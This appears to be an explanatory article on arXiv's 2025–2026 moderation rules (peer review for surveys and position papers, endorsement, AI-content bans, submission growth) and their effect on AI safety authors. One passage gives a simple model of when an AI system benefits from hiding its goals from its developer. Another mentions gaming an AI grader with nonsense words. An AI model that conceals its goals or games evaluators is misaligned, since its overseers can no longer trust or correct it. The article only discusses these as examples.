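Other repositories have also become stricter. SocArXiv, which serves the social sciences, stopped accepting most papers about AI for 90 days, including those with theories about its future. It made exceptions for work that a peer-reviewed journal had accepted and, case by case, for empirical studies of AI in society. Cohen (2026) then announced a permanent AI policy. He wrote that SocArXiv wanted to keep out "slop" without spending too long on each paper, and to help the many independent researchers who want to meet scholarly standards but need guidance.

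Journals are slower and not necessarily more likely to accept AI safety papers. A paper on economic growth and existential risk from AI by the economist Klaus Prettner and a co-author was well received at several conferences, but journal editors rejected it seven times without sending it to referees.

MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, proposed a journal for careful theoretical work that deserves more scrutiny than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference. It would pay its reviewers and publish with each paper a summary they wrote, explaining whom the paper is for and what its weaknesses are. They hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. This would be much faster than the usual route for an author whom arXiv has told to resubmit once a journal has accepted the paper.

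Even this journal might not take everything the forums publish. One of its organisers, when asked about speculative philosophy, replied that they could only review fields in which they had a good editor, and that even "a slight perception of softness" could hurt a new journal. People who care about alignment therefore shared some of the doubts an arXiv moderator might have about loosely argued conceptual work.

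### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Later refusals are harder to connect with AI safety. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn described one in *Is AI killing scientific reform?* (2026). arXiv told her that her submission did not "contain sufficient original or substantive scholarly research". She objected that publication decisions are poor indicators of quality, and that it would be better to let authors publish and let readers judge the work later. arXiv has used the same wording in at least one other rejection letter, so a safety researcher who receives it learns little about what was wrong. CERN Courier reported in 2026 that arXiv's rejection rates had risen generally, which makes a single refusal even weaker evidence of bias against one subject.

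Some authors now turn to arXiv after LessWrong's moderators reject their work. One author repeatedly questioned three chatbots about the risk of human extinction and reported that they converged on estimates of 55% to 80%. According to the author, LessWrong rejected the paper under a policy against research that treats language models as test subjects. The author then asked for an endorsement to post it in cs.AI. LessWrong has also turned away newcomers whose posts mostly link to papers on open repositories, saying that such posts have usually been crackpot material or AI-generated speculation.

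## October 2025: surveys and position papers must pass peer review first

On 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section announced a stricter practice for review articles (surveys), which summarise existing research without reporting new results, and position papers, which argue for a view or an agenda. According to *Attention Authors*, the section will consider such a paper only after a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted it.

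### What authors have to do

Authors must submit documentation of the peer review, such as a journal reference and a DOI (an article's permanent identifier). According to 404 Media, arXiv told authors that papers without this documentation "will be likely to be rejected", which leaves moderators some room to accept an unreviewed paper. Moderators can also decline a reviewed one.

Acceptance at a workshop, a small meeting often attached to a large conference, is generally not enough. arXiv told authors that workshop reviewing is usually less rigorous than ordinary peer review. Some alignment researchers agree. *An alignment journal features and policies*, a plan for a journal in their field, says that workshops sometimes support high-quality research but criticizes their "poor quality filters" and lack of formal publications that would help a career.

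If arXiv declines a paper, its author can appeal once a journal or conference has accepted it. There is little point in appealing earlier, since arXiv does not consider repeated requests that contain no new information, according to *Appealing a moderation decision*.

Ordinary research papers do not need to pass peer review first. The Decoder reported that this includes research on how technology affects society, so an experiment on whether chatbots change people's political opinions can still go straight to cs.CY. Some early readers thought the rule was much broader. 404 Media's story initially gave the impression that arXiv had stopped taking any computer science paper still under review, but the outlet later corrected it.

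The rule also applies only to computer science. stat.ML belongs to the statistics section and econ.TH to economics, so read literally, the rule does not cover a survey with either as its primary category. An author can't rely on this, because moderators can move a survey of language model safety from stat.ML to a cs category.

### A change of practice or of policy?

arXiv told authors that its policy had not changed. Its argument was that review articles and position papers had never been among its accepted content types, and that moderators had let some in at their own discretion. According to 404 Media, they did so when a paper was of academic interest and came from a known researcher.

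The official list, *Policies for specific content types*, partly supports this. Review articles appear neither among the typically acceptable types, which include articles, theses, books and lecture notes, nor among the typically unacceptable ones, which include book reviews, posters and patent applications. The entry on books even allows "current reviews that are of interest to professional researchers", so arXiv evidently did not object to summaries of existing work as such.

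arXiv's argument is stronger for position papers. The list excludes opinion pieces, and 404 Media described a position paper as the academic equivalent of one. It also excludes proposals for future research. Read strictly, that would have ruled out much of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

The distinction between practice and policy makes no difference to most authors. Before the announcement, a newcomer with a good survey needed a moderator who thought it worth posting. Now referees must approve it first, which takes much longer. The distinction matters more for other subjects, because arXiv said that other categories might change their moderation practices if they saw a similar rise in surveys and position papers.

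### The reasons arXiv gave

arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of review articles every month. Most were "little more than annotated bibliographies", meaning lists of papers with a short description of each, and did not discuss open research questions in any depth. Language models had made them easy to produce. The Decoder's summary adds that such papers used to be rare and of high quality, which is why moderators had been able to handle them as exceptions.

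Total submissions were rising too. arXiv received 26,000 in September 2025, about a quarter more than a year earlier, according to Singh (2025), who interviewed Ginsparg for an article published the day before the announcement. Ginsparg had found that rejections had risen sharply since 2023. He attributed the growth in submissions mainly to new authors rather than to established ones lowering their standards. Some believed a chatbot's praise of their ideas. Others were padding their CVs with surveys that had no real content, or citing one another to inflate their citation counts.

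Ginsparg called arXiv's traditional filter "career review". A moderator would look at a paper briefly to see whether its author knew the field's methods and earlier work. A brief look is much less informative when the text is AI-generated, because the abstract and even single paragraphs can seem reasonable, and a reader finds the missing steps only by following the whole argument.

This is a particular problem with surveys, since they contain no new experiment or proof that a moderator could look for. Their value depends on which papers the author chose and how well the author connected them. Judging that takes much more time than moderators have, so arXiv now leaves it to referees.

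Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's computer science committee, pointed to the new position paper tracks at AAAI, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main AI conferences. These tracks give researchers a way to get position papers peer reviewed. They probably also encourage researchers to write more of them, some of which would have gone to arXiv while under review without the new rule.

NeurIPS (2026) later found that AI-written text was much more common in position papers than in another of its tracks. The track's chairs used a detector made by the company Pangram, which splits a paper into passages of roughly 300 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. The last column shows how many papers had every passage flagged:

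| Submissions | Papers tested | All passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Position papers, 2025 | 536 | 8.2% |
| Datasets and benchmarks, 2025 | 996 | 0.4% |
| Position papers, 2026 | 971 | 28.2% |
| Evaluations and datasets, 2026 | 996 | 2.1% |

In 2025, the detector fully flagged position papers about 20 times as often as papers on datasets. Argumentative style does not seem to explain this. The chairs also tested 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability, which predate ChatGPT and many of which are similar in style, and the detector flagged fewer than half of the passages in each. The results support arXiv's decision to treat position papers differently from other research, though they don't show that the flagged papers were bad, and people who submit to NeurIPS may differ from those who post on arXiv.

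### Safety papers that would have had to wait

AI safety depends on surveys and position papers more than most of computer science does. Its literature includes research agendas, threat models (accounts of how an AI system could cause harm), surveys, and proposals for laws or company rules. About ten of the 22 papers in the earlier table of categories are agendas, reviews, conceptual papers or governance papers, though that sample leaned towards cs.CY and so probably exaggerates their share. The peer review requirement mostly doesn't affect technical work, which is the larger part of recent safety research.

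Several influential papers would have needed prior acceptance under the rule. *Concrete Problems* sets out an agenda and apparently never appeared in a journal or at a conference. *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions*, by Peter Park and colleagues, is on Gwern Branwen's *‘AI safety’ tag* list. arXiv posted it in August 2023, before the journal *Patterns* published it in May 2024.

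*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, would have been delayed longer. It argues that AI systems trained with current methods could learn to deceive people and seek power. It went on arXiv in August 2022 but did not appear at a major conference until ICLR in 2024. The authors revised it in between, partly in response to readers, so the version ICLR accepted may have benefited from the early posting.

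In March 2025 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager posted a paper in cs.CY arguing that outside evaluations of companies' AI systems need to protect the privacy of both sides. Its title begins with "Position", so a moderator applying the rule would easily recognize it as a position paper.

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* is a harder case. It is plainly a review, and although governments nominated many of its expert advisers, that is not the same as acceptance by a journal or conference. A moderator might still make an exception for it, as arXiv used to do for reviews by known researchers.

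### Four imagined manuscripts

The next table applies the rule to four papers that no journal or conference has accepted. The outcomes are predictions, not decisions by arXiv.

| Manuscript | Probable type | Probable outcome | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A survey of 200 papers on interpretability | Review article | Declined | High |
| A proposal to license the training of very large AI models | Position paper | Declined | Moderate |
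| An argument that AI systems may hide their goals, with a formal model | Position paper or research | Could go either way | Low |
| Tests of ten models' hacking skills, followed by a long policy discussion | Research | Posted | Moderate |

The interpretability survey is the easiest to classify. Running the published methods on the same set of models and reporting which worked best could change the outcome, because that comparison would be a new result and the survey would become the background to it.

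The licensing proposal has a better chance if it is detailed. *Moderating principles* (2022), a guide to judging submissions, advises that short papers that sketch an idea for future work but have no results do not qualify as scholarly articles, even if a workshop or conference has published them. It adds that "more fully worked out proposals" might. The advice predates arXiv's rule and concerns research proposals, so it is only a rough guide to how moderators would treat a proposal for a law. Interviews with regulators or an analysis of existing licensing schemes would make the paper look more like research on technology and society, which is exempt.

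A paper that surveys people is not a survey in arXiv's sense, because it produces new data. For example, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, one of the governance papers in the earlier table, collected expert opinions.

The argument about hidden goals shows how hard it can be to distinguish an argument from a result. Suppose a system gains *b* from hiding its goals successfully and loses *c* if its developer catches it, which happens with probability *p*. The system benefits on average from hiding if (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc*, which means *p* is less than *b*/(*b* + *c*). If the loss from being caught is four times the gain from success, hiding benefits the system on average only when the chance of detection is below 20%.

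The conclusion is mathematically correct, but it follows from the assumptions in two lines, so moderators could disagree about whether the paper is a simple theoretical result or an opinion with some algebra added. The authors would have a stronger case if they proved something less obvious, such as how the threshold changes when the system can learn from earlier inspections.

The paper on hacking reports an experiment, and the rule does not limit how much discussion may follow the results. The main risk is the abstract, since moderators rely on it for most decisions. If the abstract opens with three sentences on what governments should do, a busy moderator may mistake the paper for a position paper and put it on hold. Splitting the manuscript in two would not help, because the policy half would have no results.

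Authors therefore have a reason to present arguments as findings. "We show that licensing would reduce risk" sounds more like research than "we argue that governments should license AI", even if the rest of the paper is the same, so a moderator who reads only abstracts will sometimes favor the less candid author.

### Delay and early feedback

Waiting for peer review can keep a paper off arXiv until after governments have made the decision it addresses. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for stronger regulation, went on arXiv in late October 2023, days before the first international AI Safety Summit, held in Britain. *Science* published a revised version in May 2024. Under the current rule, arXiv would probably not have posted the paper until months after the summit.

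But the authors had also put the paper on their own website, so officials did not need arXiv to read it. Losing the arXiv listing would mostly have affected researchers, who would have missed the paper in the daily mailings and found it harder to cite. A less famous group would lose more, because few people visit an unknown author's website.

Good work can also take a long time to get past journal editors. *Futures*, an interdisciplinary journal about the future, was one of the journals that rejected Prettner's paper on growth and existential risk. According to *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI* (2025), it considered the topic outside its scope. arXiv's rule would not have affected this paper if the authors had submitted it to the economics section. But a journal could reject a safety researcher's cs.CY position paper for the same reason, and that would also keep the paper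 off arXiv.

Other objections concerned the purpose of preprints. One commenter in a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News (dw64, 2025) wrote that demanding peer-reviewed papers amounts to telling authors to "go away", because they post on arXiv to get comments early. Once a journal has accepted a survey, it is usually too late for readers to point out a missing line of research. Authors can collect comments elsewhere, and the Stanford Digital Repository invited the university's authors to post affected papers there, but neither option reaches subscribers to arXiv's mailings.

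### Junior authors

Surveys are useful to the people who write them. Another commenter in the same discussion noted that writing one makes researchers properly read papers they had only skimmed and work out how they fit together. A doctoral student can write a survey without a large computing budget, and it may be the first work that gets the student noticed by other researchers. Students also have less time than professors to wait for a journal, since they may be applying for jobs within the year.

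If moderators made exceptions for surveys by known researchers, though, an unknown student was already at a disadvantage under the older practice. Referees at many conferences don't see authors' names, so they may judge the student's survey more fairly than a moderator who recognises some names and not others. The new rule makes junior authors wait longer, but it is not clear that it lowers their chances of eventually getting a good survey onto arXiv.

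### Whether another rule would have worked better

The same commenter proposed that arXiv credit AI-written papers to the model that wrote them and treat concealment as plagiarism, with a public record of the offence. This would spare careful human authors. The reply was that volunteers would still have to investigate every suspicious paper, which was the work arXiv wanted to avoid. arXiv could also have opened a separate category for unreviewed surveys and position papers. Readers would have known that these papers were unreviewed, but arXiv would still have had to screen submissions or let the category fill with worthless ones.

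One weakness of AI screening is that it can be gamed. One commenter had trained a small model to write text that a much stronger model would rate highly, and the small model ended up getting the top score with a few nonsense words. Authors could look for similar tricks if they knew which system arXiv was using.

arXiv's solution depends on conferences and journals being able to cope. In 2026 the NeurIPS chairs rejected 178 position papers, 18.4% of the total, without review because they judged that AI had written too much of the text. They asked the authors of another 123 to show that people had done the substantive work. The chairs complained that AI-generated submissions impose the cost of checking on reviewers, which is close to arXiv's complaint about its moderators. The rule may have sent more such papers their way, but the tracks were new and AI use was increasing everywhere, so its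 contribution is unclear.

Conferences can still deal with the problem better than arXiv can. They can require authors to declare how they used AI, ask for drafts as evidence and assign several reviewers to a paper. An arXiv moderator has about a minute per paper and can't do any of these things.

### Enforcement since the announcement

arXiv does not appear to have published figures on how many papers it has declined under the rule, and no confirmed case of an AI safety paper declined for lack of peer review is publicly known. CERN Courier reported in July 2026 that the number of submissions on hold had grown even faster than the number of rejections. Those trends cover all of arXiv and every kind of paper. Rejections had also been rising for more than two years before the rule, so the increase cannot measure its effect.

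The refusal Hahn described in January 2026 is not clear evidence either, because the reason she quoted was a lack of substantive research, not missing proof of acceptance.

Conceptual and governance papers on AI safety have continued to appear in arXiv's computer science section. Among the papers in the earlier table, *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* is from March 2026 and *Constructive Alignment* is from July. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, also from July, was written for a workshop, and its acceptance there would generally not have satisfied the rule if a moderator had considered it a position paper. These examples do not show how strictly moderators apply the rule, because some may have passed peer review first and others may have counted as research.

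arXiv had made no known announcement extending the rule to another section by December 2026. It does ask some authors returning from a suspension, in any subject, for peer-reviewed work, but that condition depends on the author's conduct, not the type of paper.

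## January 2026: a university email address is no longer enough for endorsement

On 21 January 2026 arXiv stopped treating an email address at a university or other recognised research institution as enough to endorse a newcomer. It had tried the stricter rule in mathematics in December 2025 before extending it to every subject. The rule applies to newcomers whatever type of paper they submit, including reports of experiments, unlike the peer review requirement, which covers only surveys and position papers.

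A newcomer can now qualify in two ways:

- **An institutional address and a claimed paper.** arXiv endorses people automatically if they have an institutional email address and are already registered as an author of an arXiv paper, such as one that a co-author uploaded.
- **A personal endorsement.** An established arXiv author in the same field vouches for the newcomer, using the code that arXiv sends.

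The first route requires both the address and the paper. *Math Endorsement* tells authors who have claimed a paper but use a personal address to switch to an institutional one. The paper probably also has to be in the section of arXiv to which the author is now submitting. Nicola Jones (2026) wrote in *arXiv cuts down on AI slop*, a short version of an article for the journal *Science*, that people who had already posted in the same disciplinary section did not need an endorsement. A physicist who moves into AI safety may therefore need an endorser for computer science despite years of physics papers on arXiv.

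arXiv no longer automatically endorses most authors from known institutions, although older copies of its general help page still describe the old policy.

### Why arXiv stopped relying on email addresses

Sigurdsson told CERN Courier that arXiv's early users were professional researchers who risked their reputations if they posted bad work. A first-time submitter may have no reputation to lose. Under the old rule, a university's name partly substituted for a personal reputation, although universities don't check what people submit from their email addresses.

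Chatbots made the weakness easier to exploit. Singh reported that Ginsparg's son asked one how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, it produced a complete LaTeX paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv. When he asked whether his lack of expertise would be a problem, the chatbot advised registering with an institutional email address. Singh noted that people can also have such addresses through a hospital or as alumni, and suggested that a person should vouch for every first-time submitter. arXiv introduced a similar rule less than three months later.

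Ralph Wijers, an Amsterdam astronomer who was then chair of arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. His figures appear in the full *Science* article, which 张 (2026) translated into Chinese. Moderators had declined an average of 4% of submissions for years, but Wijers estimated that the rate had risen to between 10% and 12%. At about 20,000 submissions a month, declined papers would have increased from 800 to between 2,000 and 2,400. His example of a paper that moderators could reject at a glance had 50 subsections, some without any real text, in four pages.

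In Ginsparg's data, rejections climbed from 2023, whereas Wijers said his team saw no change until 2024. He said AI-generated rubbish grew exponentially from early 2025, starting in computer science. Both considered newcomers the main source. Wijers said nearly all of this material came from first-time submitters, and thought many were junior researchers who wanted a publication to help get a job or a place in graduate school.

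Most first-time submissions may still be legitimate. For example, if newcomers sent 5,000 papers a month and 1,500 were worthless, the other 3,500, or 70%, would be legitimate, but the people submitting them would also have to meet the new requirement. arXiv does not appear to have published the actual share of first submissions that it declines.

Wijers's stronger argument was that language models will improve until moderators find it difficult or impossible to tell fake papers from real ones. Checking the author could still help then, if endorsers know the people they vouch for. But endorsement is normally a one-time check, so a newcomer who gets through can keep submitting, up to the monthly limit arXiv introduced later in 2026. It also doesn't screen people who already had accounts in good standing.

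### Four newcomers to AI safety

The table below applies the old and new rules to four hypothetical people who want to submit their first paper to the computer science section. None of them has claimed an earlier arXiv paper.

| Newcomer | Before 21 January 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student whose supervisor has papers on arXiv | Usually endorsed automatically through the university address | Asks the supervisor to endorse or upload the paper |
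| Fellow in a safety training programme, with a published co-author | Usually automatic with a university address; otherwise asks the co-author | Asks the co-author to endorse or upload the paper |
| Employee of a new nonprofit that evaluates AI models | Automatic only if arXiv recognises the nonprofit | Needs an endorser |
| Independent researcher with no contacts | Needs an endorser | Needs an endorser |

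The doctoral student should have little trouble finding an endorser, since arXiv recommends asking a thesis adviser. But not every adviser with papers on arXiv can endorse. The papers may be too old or in statistics, or students may have uploaded them and the adviser never claimed them. If the adviser can submit to computer science but not endorse, they can upload a joint paper, because only the submitter needs an endorsement. The student can then claim that paper and, with a university address, submit the next one without asking anyone for an endorsement.

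Safety training programmes usually pair newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months, so a fellow often has a suitable co-author. Asking for an endorsement is better than letting the co-author upload the paper, because an endorsement also covers the fellow's later papers in the same area. If the co-author uploads the paper, a fellow with only a personal email address will still need an endorsement for a second paper written alone.

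If someone at the nonprofit has enough recent computer science papers, that person could endorse the rest of the staff in a day. If nobody qualifies, the organisation needs an outsider's help and cannot quickly produce its own endorser. Suppose computer science requires three papers, as applicants report, and one employee gets endorsed and submits papers in March, June and September. She cannot endorse her colleagues until December, when the third paper is three months old.

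The formal requirement has not changed for independent researchers, unless they have an alumni address that arXiv used to accept. But they may find it harder to get an endorsement, because people with university addresses but no supervisor are now looking for endorsers too.

The change may matter most to academics whose colleagues do not post in computer science, a group not in the table. A law lecturer with a paper on AI treaties could previously have submitted it to cs.CY using her university address. Now she needs an endorsement from someone with enough computer science papers, who may know little about treaties. AI safety attracts many such academics because it draws on law and philosophy as well as computer science.

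### How newcomers look for endorsers

People without a supervisor or suitable co-author often ask for an endorser in public. After LessWrong rejected the paper on extinction risk, its author asked on that site for a cs.AI endorser and offered to share the draft. In May 2026 an independent researcher asked on Hugging Face's forum for help with a first paper, also for cs.AI. The paper proposed a program that would check every plan an AI agent makes against an organisation's rules before the agent could carry it out. Neither post shows whether anyone agreed to endorse.

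Some people include their endorsement code in a public request, as Østerbye did when he emailed a programmers' mailing list with his first paper attached. This is risky because an endorser can also use the code to vote against the author. It is safer to publish an abstract and send the code privately to someone who has read the paper and wants to help.

arXiv's own advice is to write to a few authors of papers that the manuscript cites. For an AI safety paper, those are people who work on the same problem and can judge it more easily than a general forum's readers can. *Math Endorsement* adds that a request may include a link to the manuscript or to the author's profile on ORCID, a public register of researchers and their work.

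Endorsers still vouch only that the author knows the field and that the paper fits the subject, not for its results. Singh had suggested a more demanding system in which co-authors or colleagues would vouch for the paper's reasoning.

Some endorsers set stricter conditions of their own. Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, says that generative AI has increased the number of requests he receives. His *ArXiv Endorsement Protocol* requires strangers to pass three checks:

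1. They must have a LinkedIn profile with the site's identity verification, to show that they are real people.
2. They must send a complete draft, which he skims to see whether it is a genuine contribution suitable for arXiv.
3. The draft must pass an automated AI review of its scientific soundness, clarity and fit with the subject.

A published procedure helps newcomers because they know in advance what to send. The AI review is the least reassuring step, because a fluent but empty paper could pass it too. Monperrus describes it only as a quick filter and doesn't treat it as a substitute for peer review. Other established authors don't consider requests from strangers at all. One astronomer tells people not to ask, because there are too many requests to sort through.

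### The dispute over fairness

On Hacker News, the user mindcrime supported arXiv's reasons but was distressed that independent researchers would find it much harder to post a first paper, when it was already hard for people without connections. This overstates the change in the rule itself, because most people without an institutional address already needed an endorser. But posting could become much harder for them if endorsers respond to the extra requests by refusing more of them.

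Brian Nosek, director of the Center for Open Science, which maintains OSF, took a similar position. In the article that 张 translated, he called the rule reasonable for arXiv but warned that at smaller, less established preprint servers it could exclude legitimate researchers without strong academic ties. arXiv has many more potential endorsers than those servers, but this does not help a newcomer if none of them reply.

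The most detailed complaint came from an independent researcher who wrote to arXiv's support staff on 11 January 2026, before the new rule, arguing that the endorsement requirement put some groups at an unfair disadvantage. After the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions" and that it kept no list of potential endorsers beyond what its site already showed. The exchange ended on 16 January, and the researcher published it in April with *Open Letter* (2026), which argues that arXiv broke Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, a US law against disability discrimination in federally funded programmes.

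The exchange took place five days before the January change took effect, so the complaint is evidence only about endorsement in general. Disability can plausibly make endorsement harder to get, since someone who cannot travel to conferences or hold a regular research post has fewer chances to meet endorsers. The legal argument is less certain. It relied on Cornell's federal funding, and arXiv has since left Cornell, so a similar complaint today would depend partly on how the new corporation is funded. No court or government agency is known to have ruled on the case.

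arXiv defends endorsement as a fair and sustainable way to check that contributors belong to the scientific community. In one respect the new rule is fairer than the old one, which excused an inexperienced student at a known university from a check that an experienced independent researcher had to pass. Now both need someone to vouch for them. But the student can usually ask a supervisor, so the rule replaces an advantage based on institutions with one based on contacts, and the same people often have both.

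arXiv has also long said that people who cannot get an endorsement are free to post elsewhere. This has become less helpful. OSF, where Byrnes put the book that arXiv had declined, closed its general preprint service to new submissions in August 2025 because most of what it received was poor. PsyArXiv, a psychology server hosted by OSF, started screening papers before posting them instead of afterwards.

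*Open Letter* proposes another solution, in which arXiv would accept a newcomer's paper as frozen or provisional and someone there with the authority to review it would decide what to do. This would help people without contacts, but people submitting AI-generated papers could use it too. If 1,000 people a month did so and each paper took ten minutes to review, reviewing them would take about 167 hours a month. arXiv could reduce the load by reserving this route for people who need a disability accommodation or who can show that they approached several suitable endorsers without success. That would be a reasonable compromise, because it would give these people a way in without opening the route to everyone.

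### Whether the rule has reduced poor submissions

arXiv does not appear to have published any figures on first-time submitters before and after the change. Nor are there public data on how many newcomers to AI safety it has delayed or discouraged.

Boboris reported 40,363 total submissions for September 2026, about 55% more than the 26,000 of a year earlier. From September 2024 to September 2025, the increase was only about a quarter. This faster growth does not prove that the rule failed to keep out newcomers with poor papers. Boboris also wrote that open repositories were seeing a sharp rise in submissions per author, so established authors using AI tools could account for much of the growth.

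Rejections are not a much better measure. They were still rising in mid-2026, so endorsement did not solve the problem on its own, but there might have been even more without it. A falling rejection rate would also have been ambiguous, since it could mean fewer people were submitting bad papers or moderators were missing more of them.

arXiv could learn more from having introduced the rule in mathematics first. For several weeks, newcomers in mathematics faced the new rule while those in computer science still faced the old one. If first submissions fell in mathematics but not in computer science, the rule was probably responsible. The period was short and included the winter holidays, so arXiv would also have to compare it with the same weeks in earlier years.

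Even a clear fall in submissions would not show whether the missing papers were good, because moderators do not see a paper whose author never finds an endorser. To find out, arXiv could contact a sample of people who requested an endorsement code but never submitted, and ask to read what they had planned to post.

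## May to December 2026: bans, delays and a monthly limit

Endorsement normally checks an author once, before the first submission. In May 2026 arXiv announced a penalty that can apply to any author, including professors with hundreds of papers. Dietterich wrote on X that authors who submit a language model's output without checking it face a one-year ban.

The ban enforces an older policy. arXiv lets authors use AI tools if they report any significant use, and each author is fully responsible for the paper's contents, including passages a chatbot wrote. Someone who reports using a model and checks its output is unlikely to be banned.

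### What counts as evidence

Dietterich's condition, as 404 Media quoted it, is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check the model's output. Examples include a hallucinated reference (a citation to a paper that doesn't exist) and a comment from the model left in the paper, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note that the numbers in a table are only illustrative. Dietterich argued that readers can't trust anything else in a paper that contains such an error.

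An ordinary mistake should not lead to a ban. Dietterich held authors responsible for errors and bias from a model, but tied the penalty to evidence that nobody had checked the model's output. A wrong step in a proof is not such evidence, since careful authors make mistakes too. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) gave a broader version of the rule, in which errors or bias from a model would be enough for a ban.

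arXiv uses software to find suspect papers, and readers can file a complaint about a paper that is already public, according to CERN Courier. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, said arXiv's staff then have to judge each case and deal with any appeal.

Safety papers could cause false alarms because many quote language models at length. A study of flattery, for example, might include in its data a chatbot's offer to make further changes. A program that searches for such phrases might not recognise the quotation, though a person would. Authors can reduce this risk by labelling transcripts clearly.

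### Who is banned, and for how long

arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. A ten-person safety group that signs a paper together could therefore lose access for a year because one member pasted in an unchecked bibliography.

Sigurdsson told CERN Courier about two exceptions. If a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv relies on the collaboration to find and discipline whoever posted it, though arXiv may also suspend that person. If someone added co-authors without their knowledge, arXiv treats this as serious misconduct and would generally refer the case to the institutions involved.

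Accounts differ on what happens after the one-year ban. Dietterich said that a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept the authors' later papers before arXiv will take them. Ars Technica (2026) described this requirement as permanent, which would mean these authors could never again use arXiv to share work before peer review. Sigurdsson's later and more detailed account is milder. Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and only some must submit peer-reviewed work, depending on the reason for the suspension. This condition typically ends after three such papers. An author who keeps publishing in journals during the ban could have all three ready when it expires.

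Some academics still thought a year too harsh for a first offence. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin disagreed, because authors can appeal and because she expected the ban to fall mainly on paper mills, which sell authorship of papers. Sigurdsson wrote in a comment quoted by the blog Economist Writing Every Day that outsiders don't see the papers arXiv rejects, some of which are "really really egregious". He said the extra penalty was largely meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from trying repeatedly.

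### Whether arXiv can enforce the ban

Richardson supported the aim but doubted that arXiv could enforce the ban at scale. He cited a study by Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues, including Ginsparg, which found nearly 150,000 hallucinated references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. They estimate that thousands of manuscripts with such references will appear on arXiv every year. Richardson thought judging even a small fraction of these cases would be onerous, but if arXiv punished only a few offenders, the others would have little reason to change.

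If authors submitted 4,000 offending papers a year and each case took an hour, including appeals, handling them all would occupy more than two full-time employees, out of a staff of nearly 30. Handling one in ten would take only 400 hours, but someone who submitted a single careless paper would have just a 10% chance of being caught. Someone who submitted ten would have a 65% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Selective enforcement could therefore work reasonably well against repeat offenders, whom Sigurdsson most wanted to stop, even if it did little to deter one-time offenders.

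A bigger weakness is that authors can easily remove the evidence. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the researcher Raphael Wimmer used an AI writing tool to produce a paper in 54 seconds about an experiment he had never done. If the references in such a paper are real and no stray comments remain, it contains none of the evidence Dietterich described. Fabricating an experiment is still grounds for declining a paper, but a moderator reading the abstract would have no way to notice the fabrication.

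arXiv can build better detection software, but Sigurdsson warned that each tool has a short useful life because AI systems improve and users adapt to arXiv's measures. The hard part, he said, was testing new tools and putting them into service.

### Whether papers take longer to appear

In July 2026 an author whose paper had been on hold for several days tried to find out whether waits had grown across arXiv. The method was simple:

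1. Collect announcement dates from the Internet Archive's saved copies of arXiv's mailings, roughly one set every three months from January 2015 to April 2026. For the most recent 90 days, use arXiv's own pages.
2. Look up when the authors submitted each paper.
3. Count the working days in between, leaving out weekends and holidays.

Waiting times for the resulting 63,847 papers showed no sustained increase. Most papers appeared within a day or two, but a small number took much longer.

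Waits differed more between categories. These are the results, in working days, for the eight categories that matter most for AI safety:

| Category | Papers | Mean | Median | Slowest tenth waited at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cs.CY | 1,764 | 6.0 | 2 | 21 |
| cs.HC | 84 | 3.3 | 1 | 2 |
| cs.CL | 481 | 2.3 | 1 | 2 |
| cs.AI | 7,290 | 2.0 | 1 | 2 |
| cs.CR | 193 | 1.9 | 1 | 2 |
| cs.LG | 803 | 1.7 | 1 | 2 |
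| stat.ML | 1,032 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| cs.MA | 27 | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |

One in ten cs.CY papers took more than four weeks to appear, so a governance paper written for a public consultation may come out after the consultation has closed.

The delayed paper turned out to belong in cs.CY. Its author hadn't known this when submitting it, and suspected that many others made the same mistake. The data list each paper under its current primary category, so a paper that sat in the cs.AI queue for three weeks before moderators moved it counts as a slow cs.CY paper. People who choose cs.CY from the start may therefore have shorter waits than the table's figures. The table also combines papers from different years, so it can't show whether the 2025 rule on surveys and position papers has slowed cs.CY down.

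The sample is also uneven, with nine times as many papers from cs.AI as from cs.LG, although cs.LG was much larger as recently as 2023. Sampling one set of mailings every three months can miss a few bad weeks.

The most serious problem is that the data include only papers that arXiv announced. Suppose that moderators hold 100 of 1,000 submissions for two weeks and then decline 80 of them. Long waits would affect 10% of submissions but only about 2% of announced papers (20 of 920). This could explain how waiting times stayed flat while, according to CERN Courier, holds were growing even faster than rejections. The magazine added that arXiv often rejects held papers.

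The analysis is good evidence that a typical accepted paper still appeared quickly in early July 2026. It gives little information about declined papers and none about the autumn, when submissions reached new records. Dietterich said in October that the time moderators spent on bad papers could delay good ones for "days or weeks".

No comparable data exist for declines. Early in the year, Wijers estimated that arXiv was declining 10% to 12% of submissions. If that rate still held in September, arXiv declined between 4,000 and 4,800 papers that month. At the older average of 4%, it would have declined about 1,600. arXiv does not appear to have published a decline rate for cs.AI or for AI safety papers.

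### How fast submissions grew

The September figures below for 2016, 2024 and 2026 come from Boboris, who announced the monthly limit on arXiv's blog. The others come from Singh and Times Higher Education.

| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2025 | About 26,000 |
| March 2026 | More than 30,000 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

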